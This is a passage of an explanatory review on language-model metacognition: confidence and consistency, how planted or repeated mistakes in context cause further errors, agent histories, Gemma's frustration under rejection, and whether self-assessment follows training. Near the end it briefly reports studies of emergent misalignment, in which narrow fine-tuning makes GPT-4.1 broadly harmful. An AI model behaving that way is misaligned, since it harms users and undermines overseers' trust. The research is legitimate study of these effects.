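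The researchers call accuracy tracking "third-person" metacognition, because the copy has learned how well the model does on certain topics, much as an outside observer could from a list of its results. They call consistency tracking "first-person", because it depends on how the model's own belief is spread over the options. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and survived when they moved the probe to the middle layers, where accuracy tracking largely disappeared. This makes it less likely that the probe was just copying the answer probabilities, which the model computes from its last layer. However, they did not test whether another model's activations would predict consistency equally well, a test needed to show that the information is private.

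This would explain why calibration training has trouble with confident errors on new topics. A model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case the spread of its probabilities doesn't distinguish the two. Training on results can teach it that it is weak on a particular topic, but this only carries over to closely related topics. People may have a similar limitation, since Caziot and Mamassian found in 2021 that human confidence in visual judgements follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy. The models in the new study were all small and answered without reasoning, whereas a model that can check its work has more information than the spread of its first guess.

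### Making wrong answers less consistent

If confidence depends on consistency, training could instead make consistency a better guide to accuracy. Yu and colleagues sample eight answers to each question and add a second reward to the usual one for correctness. A right answer earns more when more of the other seven agree with it, and a wrong answer earns more when more of them disagree. Suppose five answers are right and three are wrong. If the three wrong answers are identical, each disagrees with five of the other seven and earns 5/7 of the second reward. If all three are different, each earns the full amount, so training encourages the model to vary its wrong answers.

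Software can then estimate confidence from how closely a new batch of answers agree, without asking the model for a number. For the Llama model, the AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.71 before training to 0.91, compared with 0.81 after training with the correctness reward alone. The average calibration error over four sets of questions fell from 17 points to 11. Accuracy on HotpotQA was lower, at 27% instead of 31%. The model doesn't learn to say how sure it is, so a user who sees only one answer gets no warning unless software samples several more and compares them.

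## Do models learn from successes and failures they can see in their context?

Training can improve a model's self-assessment, but a deployed model's weights stay fixed, so it can respond to its latest results only through its context. Researchers have found two different responses to failures in context. Suppose the context shows three sums that the model has just got wrong. The model could treat these failures as evidence about its ability, and check the fourth sum or state less confidence in it. It could also treat them as a pattern to continue, and get the fourth sum wrong too.

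### Why mistakes can lead to more mistakes

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what comes next in a text, whether or not the text is correct. For example, the training text might include many homework sheets, half by careful pupils who get 95% of sums right and half by careless pupils who get 50% right. The first answer on a new sheet then has a 72.5% chance of being right. If it is wrong, the pupil is 91% likely to be careless, and the second answer has only a 54% chance of being right. After three wrong answers in a row, the fourth has about a 50% chance of being right.

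A model that has learned this may continue a sheet of wrong answers with more wrong answers, even if it can do the sums. Its inference about the writer is sound, but the model is now the writer, so it makes its own prediction come true. The same inference would be useful if the model stated 54% confidence and still answered the sum as accurately as it could. The inference can therefore lead a model to use failures as evidence, by reporting the error it expects, or as a pattern, by making that error.

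The strength of this effect should depend on the kind of mistake. Wrong answers to different sums are usually all different, so the right answer to the next sum may still be the most likely single continuation, even after many mistakes. If the context repeats the same wrong answer to one question, the model becomes more likely to copy that answer.

### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models use failures as evidence. In a simulated job as a software contractor, a model received nine offers in a row, each for a short Python task. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether the program had passed. All of this stayed in its context for later offers.

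The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that none had. They made one sequence for each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the tasks offered at each position were solvable. A model with perfect foresight would have earned an average of 50 cents per offer.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience, reaching the ideal rate of about 50% by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profits stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make money, but the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained overconfident to the end.

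The gains came mainly from caution. Discrimination, as measured by AUROC, did not improve for Sonnet 3.5 and improved only slightly for most other models. The arithmetic of the game shows how profits could rise anyway:

average profit per offer = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts 95% of both the solvable and the unsolvable tasks earns nothing. If it becomes more selective and accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents per offer, even though it ranks the tasks no better than before. But declining half of the offers at random would still earn nothing, so the profitable models must already have had some ability to tell the tasks apart, and experience led them to use it.

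Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much more than its stated confidence, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as aversion to risk. A contractor who cared only about average profit would accept any task with a chance of success above 50%. One who accepts only tasks above 80% weighs a lost dollar four times as heavily as a gained one, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. However, a high threshold could also correct for inflated estimates. If tasks rated at 80% succeed only half the time, 80% is the right threshold. The model would then have learned something from its failures that its stated confidence did not fully show.

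Remaining overconfident after so few results can be rational. Suppose a model initially estimates its chance of success at 85%, and this estimate is weighted as heavily as ten earlier results. After four successes and four failures, the estimate should fall to 69%, which is still too high. GPT-4.1's confidence barely changed, which is harder to defend.

The researchers also told every model that failing on an accepted contract meant it had been overconfident and should be more careful, so the experiment tested whether models could apply this lesson more than whether they could work it out. They turned reasoning off, as in their forecasting experiment, although reasoning might have helped models use their earlier results.

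People can adjust their estimates with less help. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), people and models estimated their performance on tasks such as trivia questions and a drawing-recognition game, before and after doing them. Both were overconfident beforehand, but only the people appeared able to adjust afterwards, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. In its example, people who predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate 16 afterwards. Since they were still estimating, they presumably hadn't seen their scores and were judging from how the task had gone. Although people were better at adjusting their overall estimates, Barkan and colleagues note that the models in this study told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better.

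### Planted mistakes

The clearest evidence for the second use of failures, as a pattern, comes from experiments that plant mistakes in a model's history. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The context contains a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the user gives a word and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

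All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been a constant 99% per turn, it would have made an error in only 14% of its runs.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted that turn as correct if the model updated the total correctly, even if the earlier total was wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models (more than 200 billion parameters) were still nearly perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Increasing model size largely solved the problem of long contexts but not self-conditioning, perhaps because larger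 models are also better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains.

Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not show this effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement fine-tuning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of producing a likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may have worked on each turn independently because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context.

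Two findings support the second explanation. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and removing earlier turns also helped models that do not reason. But reinforcement may still be what allows models to reason independently of their earlier answers. When the researchers prompted ordinary models to reason and then removed the earlier reasoning from their history, the models stopped reasoning, apparently because the history contained only answers without reasoning. The Qwen3 models had learned through reinforcement to keep reasoning in that situation.

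A model that ignores its earlier answers avoids copying their errors but can't learn from them. If 60 of its last 99 totals were wrong, it should have lower confidence in the next one. The reasoning models' stable accuracy doesn't show that they would adjust their confidence in this way.

### Copying one wrong answer

Repeating a single mistake has a stronger effect. In *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), the user asks a multiple-choice question, the assistant gives a wrong answer, and the exchange repeats several times without correction. The researchers picked the wrong answers at random, so the model might never have chosen them by itself. They then examined the errors that seven models with 2 to 9 billion parameters made on graduate-level science questions.

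| Times the wrong answer appeared | Share of the model's errors that copied it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45–87% |
| 5 | 65–94% |
| 10 | 75–99% |

With three wrong options to choose from, chance would give 33%. Across six sets of questions, accuracy in three of the models fell by 10–42% after one mistake and by 24–62% after five. Being able to solve a question without the earlier mistakes in context did little to prevent wrong answers. Larger models were also affected. On a set of spatial reasoning problems, wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%.

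Nam and colleagues report that the models also became "more confident", meaning that their answers varied less over 50 attempts. They measured this variation as entropy, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 2 if it gives all four options equally often. After ten repetitions of a wrong answer, entropy fell from 1.16 to 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.86 to 0 for Gemma 2 9B. The models' stated confidence may not have risen along with their consistency. But Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer found that a trained model's confidence follows consistency on unfamiliar questions, so repeating a mistake could raise such a model's confidence when it should lower it.

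The user in these conversations never objects, so a model might reasonably take the earlier answers as accepted. *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) removed this ambiguity by showing the model the result of every action. The model chose among ten coloured buttons with different average rewards, and its context listed each earlier press and its reward. The researchers filled this history with random presses and then repeated the last one up to 100 times.

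Gemma 2 2B chose the button that appeared most often in its context 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14% of the time, so size helped here. But the larger model kept pressing the best button it had found so far and left others untried. When the researchers had it work out a standard formula that favours little-tried buttons, it still pressed the best button so far in 64% of the cases where it worked out the formula correctly. It used its results to judge the buttons, but often failed to account for how little evidence it had.

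Reinforcement fine-tuning on this kind of game reduced the copying. When a button appeared up to ten times in the history, the small model's rate of choosing the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, though the rate stayed high after many repetitions. Nam and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement on question-answering did little to protect models from earlier mistakes in their context, but planting mistakes in the training prompts often helped a lot. On questions about what people think and intend, with three wrong answers in its context, Qwen2.5-3B scored 48.5% after ordinary reinforcement and 69% after training with planted mistakes. The models mainly learned to withstand such mistakes, and did not reliably get better at correcting their own failed attempts over several turns.

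### Rejecting a draft and following it anyway

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested whether models copy mistakes only because they fail to notice them. They gave reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and told them to check it before writing their own. The wrong solutions came from capable open models, on problems that those models solved only some of the time. Across 11 models and eight tasks, seeing a wrong solution typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The table shows simple averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

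| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

The two strongest models lost little, so this weakness may matter much less in the best current models, at least on mathematics. For GPT-OSS-20B, the effect was large enough that accuracy fell from round to round as the model revised its own answers, while voting among independent attempts raised its accuracy.

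Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, to find out what the models were copying. A solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation at each join. The difference between two solutions is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Models that had seen a wrong draft produced solutions closer to it than those of models that had not, so they seem to have borrowed its approach even when they did not copy its answer.

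Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also separately examined the attempts in which the model itself had correctly judged the draft wrong. In these cases, the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained impaired. On one set of problems, it was right 28.5% of the time after rejecting the draft, compared with 52% without a draft. This comparison is rough because the model rejected the draft more often on some problems than on others. In Nelson and Narens's terms, GPT-OSS-20B monitored the error successfully but did not fully control its effect on the next attempt.

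Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it rejected a draft. Its accuracy with a wrong draft in context rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the same set, but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three. The model also became worse at using correct drafts, so learning to disregard earlier work is useful only if the model can tell which drafts are wrong.

### Cleaning up the record

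If past mistakes cause new ones, one remedy is to remove them from the context. This works for a running total or a mathematics problem, where the mistake exists only in the text. But an agent's mistakes can also change files, databases or bookings, and editing the context doesn't undo those changes.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. They saved the exact state of the task at 319 such points, edited the history in different ways, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. They scored each continuation by the share of the next few unfinished entries that ended up correct. These entries usually included the wrong one.

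| What the history contained | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The original mistake | 50% |
| A false record that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |
| The mistake, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The mistake, plus a note identifying it and giving the correct value | 66% |

Agents did worse with the false record than with the original mistake, even though the false record contained the right answer. Most of the loss occurred on entries other than the one marked as done, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part. The rest may have occurred because agents saw the entry marked as done and did not return to it.

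The 15-point gain from the truthful note came mainly from giving agents the correct answer rather than from telling them about a failure. In a further test, a note giving only the correct value kept most of the gain, while a note that pointed out the wrong entry without correcting it had no clear effect.

In an environment of simulated everyday apps, the researchers also varied whether a database change had actually taken effect. When it had not, agents completed 28% of tasks after a message reporting success and 45% after a message reporting failure. When it had, they completed 49% after a success message and 38% after a failure message. A false report of failure could also lead an agent to repeat an action that had already succeeded.

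These experiments rewrote a failed step but did not delete it. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a study by Gumaan that tested deletion in models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Those models repeated a failed call most often when the failed step was removed and they retried from a clean context. A visible failure can therefore prevent a repeat as well as encourage one. The effect seems to depend on whether the record contains something the agent can act on, such as a correct value or the fact that a booking did not go through.

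### Repeated rejection

Some models respond to failure with what looks like distress. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models unsolvable number puzzles and ordinary questions, and rejected every answer with messages such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high.

Google's Gemma 3 27B scored high for frustration in 35% of responses on average across the tests, and in over 70% of conversations with eight turns. Its average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. In one response it wrote, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." Gemini models also showed elevated frustration, while models from other families scored high less than 1% of the time.

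Gemma's remarks are poor evidence that it lowered its estimate of its own ability, though they read that way. The puzzles were impossible to solve, so failing at them is little evidence of how able Gemma is. The researchers also rejected its answers to simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, whether or not the answers were right. The study did not test whether Gemma's estimates of its own success became more accurate, and a model could write despairing text without changing what it would predict about its next task.

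Post-training, the training after pretraining, seems to account for much of the difference between model families. Soligo and colleagues gave several models the neutral opening of a response that had later become frustrated, and let them continue it. High frustration appeared in 6% of the post-trained Gemma's continuations, compared with 2% of the pretrained version's. The pretrained versions of Qwen and OLMo were broadly similar to Gemma's, but post-training reduced frustration in both. The researchers did not have access to the details of Gemma's training, so they could not tell which part increased frustration.

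Training Gemma to prefer the calm response over the frustrated one in 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles reduced high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3%. The reduction extended to questions unlike those in training, and scores on mathematics and reasoning tests did not fall. Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm responses did not work.

The fix made Gemma much less likely to begin such a spiral, but did not make it reliably able to leave one. When the researchers started the trained model partway through a very frustrated response, 38% of its continuations still scored high. This resembles the other cases in which models continue the text in front of them. Measurements of the model's activations suggest that the training reduced internal representations of negative emotion as well as their expression. Soligo and colleagues leave open whether the original outputs reflected coherent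 internal states, role-play or patterns learned from human writing, and the behaviour alone cannot show whether Gemma felt anything.

In 2026, Dhoot and Shah repeated the rejection test on the newer Gemma 4. Its replies still became more frustrated as the rejections accumulated, but far less so than Gemma 3's. When they replaced its first six responses with frustrated ones, its next responses were much less frustrated, whereas Gemma 3 had continued in the same tone. Gemma 4's written reasoning stayed calm and analytical even as its replies became more frustrated, although this result was uncertain. Dhoot and Shah could not identify what had changed between the two generations. Google may have changed how the model responds to failure, or may only have trained it to express less frustration.

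## When training changes what a model can do, does its self-assessment follow?

Unlike results in the context, training can change a model's abilities permanently, so a self-assessment that was right before training may be wrong afterwards. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions, and correctly says "I can answer this" for those 50 and "I can't" for the rest. Training then teaches it 25 more answers. If its judgements stay the same, it will turn down a third of the 75 questions it can now answer, and the AUROC of its judgements will fall from 1 to 0.83.

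After training, a model's self-assessment might be out of date and still match its old ability, or training might have damaged it so that it matches neither the old ability nor the new one. To tell these apart, researchers have to compare the model's new judgements with its results from both before and after training. Most studies use only the results from after training.

### More right answers, worse judgement

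Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested this on trivia. They asked each model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and measured its feeling of knowing as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They then fine-tuned seven models on questions and answers, but not on judging whether they could answer, and tested them on new questions.

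They distinguish two errors. An illusion is when the model claims it can answer a question but gets it wrong, and an omission is when it says it can't but gets it right. The table shows illusions as a share of wrong answers and omissions as a share of right ones.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 → 0.503 | 28% → 1% | 85% → 98% |
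| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 → 0.494 | 56% → 62% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 → 0.519 | 8% → 18% | 68% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 | 51% → 36% | 20% → 39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 → 0.766 | 50% → 59% | 19% → 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 → 0.793 | 62% → 73% | 8% → 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 → 0.634 | 81% → 70% | 16% → 25% |

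Accuracy rose in all seven models, while AUROC fell in six. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 12 points of accuracy but lost nearly all its ability to distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't. After training, it claimed it could answer 18% of the questions it got wrong and only 14% of those it got right.

The other falls were much smaller, and AUROC had little room to fall in the two smallest models because it started near chance. The size of the fall also depends on training details. In four versions of the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC fell by 0.04, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.17.

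If the judgements had only gone out of date, omissions should have risen, as in the example of the 100 questions. Omissions rose in four models. In the other three, illusions rose and omissions stayed level or fell, so those models had become more likely to answer "yes" in general.

These questions were not in the training set, and learning who wrote a novel doesn't help a model answer who won a battle. The accuracy gains therefore probably reflect better use of facts the models already had, or answers in the expected form, more than new knowledge. The 5,000 training questions test more directly whether self-assessment follows new knowledge. In one run, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on them rose from 68% to 87%, while its AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.46. After training, the model claimed it could answer almost all of the training questions and almost all new questions, though its accuracy on new questions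 had fallen from 67% to 55%.

Fu and colleagues also tried MEMIT, a method that edits chosen facts by changing the model's weights directly. Accuracy on 200 edited facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, while AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553. But the model answered only seven of the 200 correctly before the edit, far too few to estimate the initial AUROC reliably.

### Where the judgement forms

Fu and colleagues used causal tracing to find where in the model the judgement forms. They corrupted the name of the question's subject, which disrupts the yes-or-no judgement, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought the judgement back. In Qwen2.5 models of every size, recovery was strongest about two thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier work with the same method located factual associations about one third of the way through. Training on facts also mostly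 changed the early and middle layers, while training on judgements mostly changed the late ones.

This arrangement could explain the mismatch. The later layers turn certain patterns from the earlier layers into "yes" or "no", and training on facts may change those patterns without adjusting how the later layers convert them. However, any yes-or-no reply has to form somewhere before the last layer, and the late signal appeared whether the judgement was right or wrong. The tracing may therefore have found where the model produces its reply rather than an assessment of what it knows.

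### Training the judgement along with the facts

The models' judgement of which questions they could answer was fairly easy to restore. When Fu and colleagues trained this judgement after teaching the models new facts, AUROC ended above its original level in all seven models, and most of the accuracy gain remained. The exceptions were two older Llama 2 models, whose AUROC was 0.500 after every kind of training, which suggests that they gave every question the same score. Even where models recovered their ability to rank questions they could answer above those they couldn't, the threshold for claiming to know an answer often did not recover. In one set of runs, Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.833 but still claimed to be able to answer 82% of the questions it got wrong.

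Fu and colleagues' full method keeps facts and judgement in separate additions to the model's frozen weights. The model first answers each question in its own words. If it says Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, software replaces only the name with "Jane Austen". Training then applies only to the answer's tokens. The researchers save checkpoints during training and test which questions the model can answer at each one.

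They then train the judgement on all the checkpoints together. For the same question, the correct judgement may be "no" at an early checkpoint and "yes" at a later one, so memorising one label per question doesn't work. The judgement has to depend on something that changes in the activations as the model learns. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards the model for judging correctly and then either answering or explaining why it can't. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on new questions.

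| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67% | 0.69 | 68% | 12% |
| After training on facts | 68% | 0.60 | 60% | 28% |
| After training the judgement | 70% | 0.77 | 48% | 19% |
| After reinforcement | 69% | 0.81 | 43% | 18% |

It is unclear how much the series of checkpoints contributes. In the seven-model comparison, ordinary judgement training after training on the facts raised the same model's AUROC by 0.10 over the original. The gain here was 0.08 before reinforcement, though the set-ups differ.

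Retraining the judgement mattered more over several updates. The researchers taught the model three batches of facts in turn. When they left the judgement unchanged after the first batch, its AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.75, but illusions rose from 46% to 75%. When they retrained it after each batch, AUROC stayed at 0.80 and illusions fell to 20%. Without retraining, the judgement still ranked questions fairly well but rated the model's knowledge far too highly.

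The trained judgement also responds to things other than correctness. Among 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, its average score was 0.41 when the wrong answers were scattered and 0.81 when they nearly all agreed. The overall correlation between agreement and score was weak (0.24), but its direction matches Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer's finding that trained confidence follows consistency on unfamiliar questions.

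### Learning to describe a preference

In other experiments, models became able to describe what they had learned without any training on descriptions, but sometimes only after a delay. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, taught models the tastes of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had random weights for five attributes of one kind of product. Gregor Samsa, for example, might dislike noise in a washing machine and care little about its price. In training, the models learned to choose which of two products a character would prefer. The weights never appeared in the training text.

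In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They compared its replies with the weights they inferred from its choices. Because the intended weights were random, the model could not guess them from common sense about washing machines.

| Qwen3-32B | Choices compared with intended weights | Description compared with own choices |
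|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. At the first checkpoint, the model already chose well but could hardly describe how it chose. By the second checkpoint, its choices had improved a little, and its descriptions had improved a great deal.

The effect appeared only in large models. Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to choose well, but when all layers were trained, only the largest began to describe its new preferences. The descriptions of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has explained why. In Google's Gemma 4 family, too, only the 31-billion-parameter model learned to describe its preferences well.

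The delay may be less general. The Qwen run in the table used the best of 15 training settings, which the researchers selected partly for accurate descriptions. In Gemma, either the two abilities rose together or the descriptions stayed poor. When the researchers let the Qwen model reason before replying, its descriptions were comparatively good throughout. This suggests that the model at checkpoint 1000 had the necessary information but could not put it into words immediately. By reasoning first, it might generate a few hypothetical choices and work out the weights from them.

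### Why earlier layers might help

Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of the training, layer by layer, to find how the two checkpoints differed. In the later checkpoint, the preferences were five or six layers earlier, out of 64. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B, which normally failed to describe its preferences, and its descriptions became much more accurate. Training only the later layers did not have this effect.

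They also estimated which layers mattered most for each task in 64 models, half of which described their preferences accurately. In the accurate models, layer 38 mattered most for both choosing and describing. In the others, layer 38 still mattered most for describing, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing. Layers run in order, so a process at layer 38 cannot use what the model computes at layer 49. The researchers hypothesize that a model already has some machinery for putting information into words, and that training makes a preference reportable when it stores the preference early enough for that machinery to use. They do not know why the preference moves.

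However, reporting a preference only requires a model to restate something that already determines its choices, while reporting its competence also requires it to judge whether its answers are true. Storing information early does not seem to be enough for that. In Fu and colleagues' tracing, the facts come before the judgement and so should be available to it, but the judgement still failed to reflect them.

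### Changes in behaviour that models can report

Models can report some simpler changes too. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuned models can describe behaviours that their training examples only implied, without training on self-descriptions. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) built on this work and found that a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, is enough to produce this ability, and that adding a single direction to the activations reproduces the full effect on behaviour.

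One such push could change both a model's conduct and its self-description without the model monitoring either. Gains in competence are rarely so uniform. A model that has learned 70 more facts has no new general tendency to describe, so it has to judge each question separately.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on wrong answers to trivia questions, makes a model harmful more broadly. They then realigned the misaligned models with further training. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models rated themselves. A similar test for competence would be to ask a model trained on wrong trivia answers how many trivia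 questions it would get right.

A more general approach is to train a model to report how it has changed. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an "introspection adapter", which learns from many fine-tuned versions of one model, each paired with an account of how its behaviour changed. Researchers then attach the adapter to a version it was not trained on and prompt the model to report what is different. As with Fu and colleagues' checkpoints, the training covers many versions of the weights rather than one. Researchers could use changes in accuracy as the labels.

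### A record that goes out of date

Training a model on a record of its own behaviour creates another problem, because the training also changes that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar, who had found that untrained models' self-descriptions were mostly generic, fine-tuned four models to predict their own acquiescence, or tendency to agree, in different categories of question, and then measured it again. The last three columns of the table are correlations.

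| Model | Average change in behaviour | Self-prediction before training | After, with new behaviour | After, with old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

All four models predicted their own behaviour better after training. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, still partly describes how it behaved before training. By their correlations, that description fits Qwen better, because Llama's predictions match its new behaviour more closely than its old behaviour, while Qwen's are closer to its old behaviour.

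Some of the improvement did not require self-knowledge. On a separate test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Llama's, by 0.13, because the training had made Llama more typical. The training did not consistently improve predictions of accuracy across academic subjects, although models differ so little there that there was little self-knowledge to gain.

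Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training, which teaches a model to predict properties of its next answer. Llama's accuracy in these predictions rose from 46% to 74% on new kinds of behaviour, but the correlation between its descriptions of its habits and its actual habits rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. A model can therefore learn to predict single answers without updating its estimate of how it usually behaves.

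### Does reinforcement produce the same lag?

A right-or-wrong reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so reinforcement learning with that reward does not directly train the model to keep its confidence up to date. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics and measured the confidence it stated after answering, on five sets of problems. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 57%, but the average AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53, and AUROC fell on every set. Damani and colleagues' model showed a similar pattern under the same kind of reward.

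Ma and colleagues conclude that reinforcement makes models more overconfident. They report an increase from 0.312 to 0.362 on a measure that counts only confidence levels that are too high, which matches their results for token probabilities. On the same measure, the error in stated confidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363. If stated confidence was too high at every level, their calibration errors imply that it averaged about 90% before training and 95% after, rising about half as much as accuracy did. This rise is poor evidence that the model detected its improvement, because the model also became worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

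Their remedy gives separate rewards for correct reasoning and accurate confidence. The confidence target combines the result of the attempt with the success rate of the current group of eight attempts, so it changes as the model improves. Calibration error fell to 0.128, and accuracy was as high as under ordinary GRPO. When they trained confidence off-policy, on attempts that did not come from the current model, the error was 0.223 and accuracy was lower.

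In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) show that a model's self-assessment can lag behind changes in its ability when the training labels are outdated. They trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger model. They labelled each problem using five attempts by the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels alone reduced the models' problem-solving performance to an average of 34% of its original level in mathematics and 20% in science. As one such model's ability fell, its judgements increasingly matched the original labels.

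After reinforcement learning on the same labels, the models' judgements stayed in line with their ability. But their ability hardly changed, so this does not show that the judgements would follow a change. Across eight mathematics and coding settings, only 4.5% of the labels differed after training, and Yang and colleagues expected random variation alone to change 5.4%. If the models had improved, the reward would still have favoured judgements that fitted their old ability.

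The same researchers simulated an outdated judgement by pairing a judgement trained for one model with a solver of another size. Qwen3-1.7B attempted almost exactly the share of problems it could solve when it used its own judgement, but 11 percentage points too many when it used one trained for the 8-billion-parameter model. Across all pairings the difference was smaller, with an average error of 7.2 points for mismatched pairs and 4.9 for matched ones. Much of what the judgement had learned was evidently about the problems rather than the solver, so a self-assessment can be out of date and still look fairly accurate.

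Reinforcement learning may make a model more accurate without improving its internal signal of when it is wrong. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on school mathematics. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and trained probes to detect them. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the probes' AUROC showed no trend for any of three kinds of mistake. However, a three-point gain leaves little room for the signal to change, and detecting a planted mistake is different from predicting success.

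No published study seems to have tested directly whether a model's self-assessment lags behind its ability during reinforcement learning. Researchers could take successive checkpoints from one training run and, at each one, ask the model to forecast its success before each answer. They could then compare the forecasts with the model's success rates at that checkpoint and at earlier ones, using the problems on which its performance had changed most. Outdated forecasts would match the earlier rates better than the current ones. If training had instead damaged the model's self-assessment, its forecasts would match neither.

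## Can a model keep what it learns from its own results?

A model keeps a lesson after a conversation ends only if software saves it in external memory or training builds it into the weights. Researchers and developers have four main ways to do this.

| Route | Who judges success | What lasts | When behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written memory | An automatic checker or the model itself | Notes in a file or database | When software adds a note to a later prompt |
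| Training on feedback | Usually the environment, such as a game or a set of software tests | Changed weights | After each training update |
| Training on self-judged rewards | The model, through its confidence or the agreement among its answers | Changed weights | After each training update |
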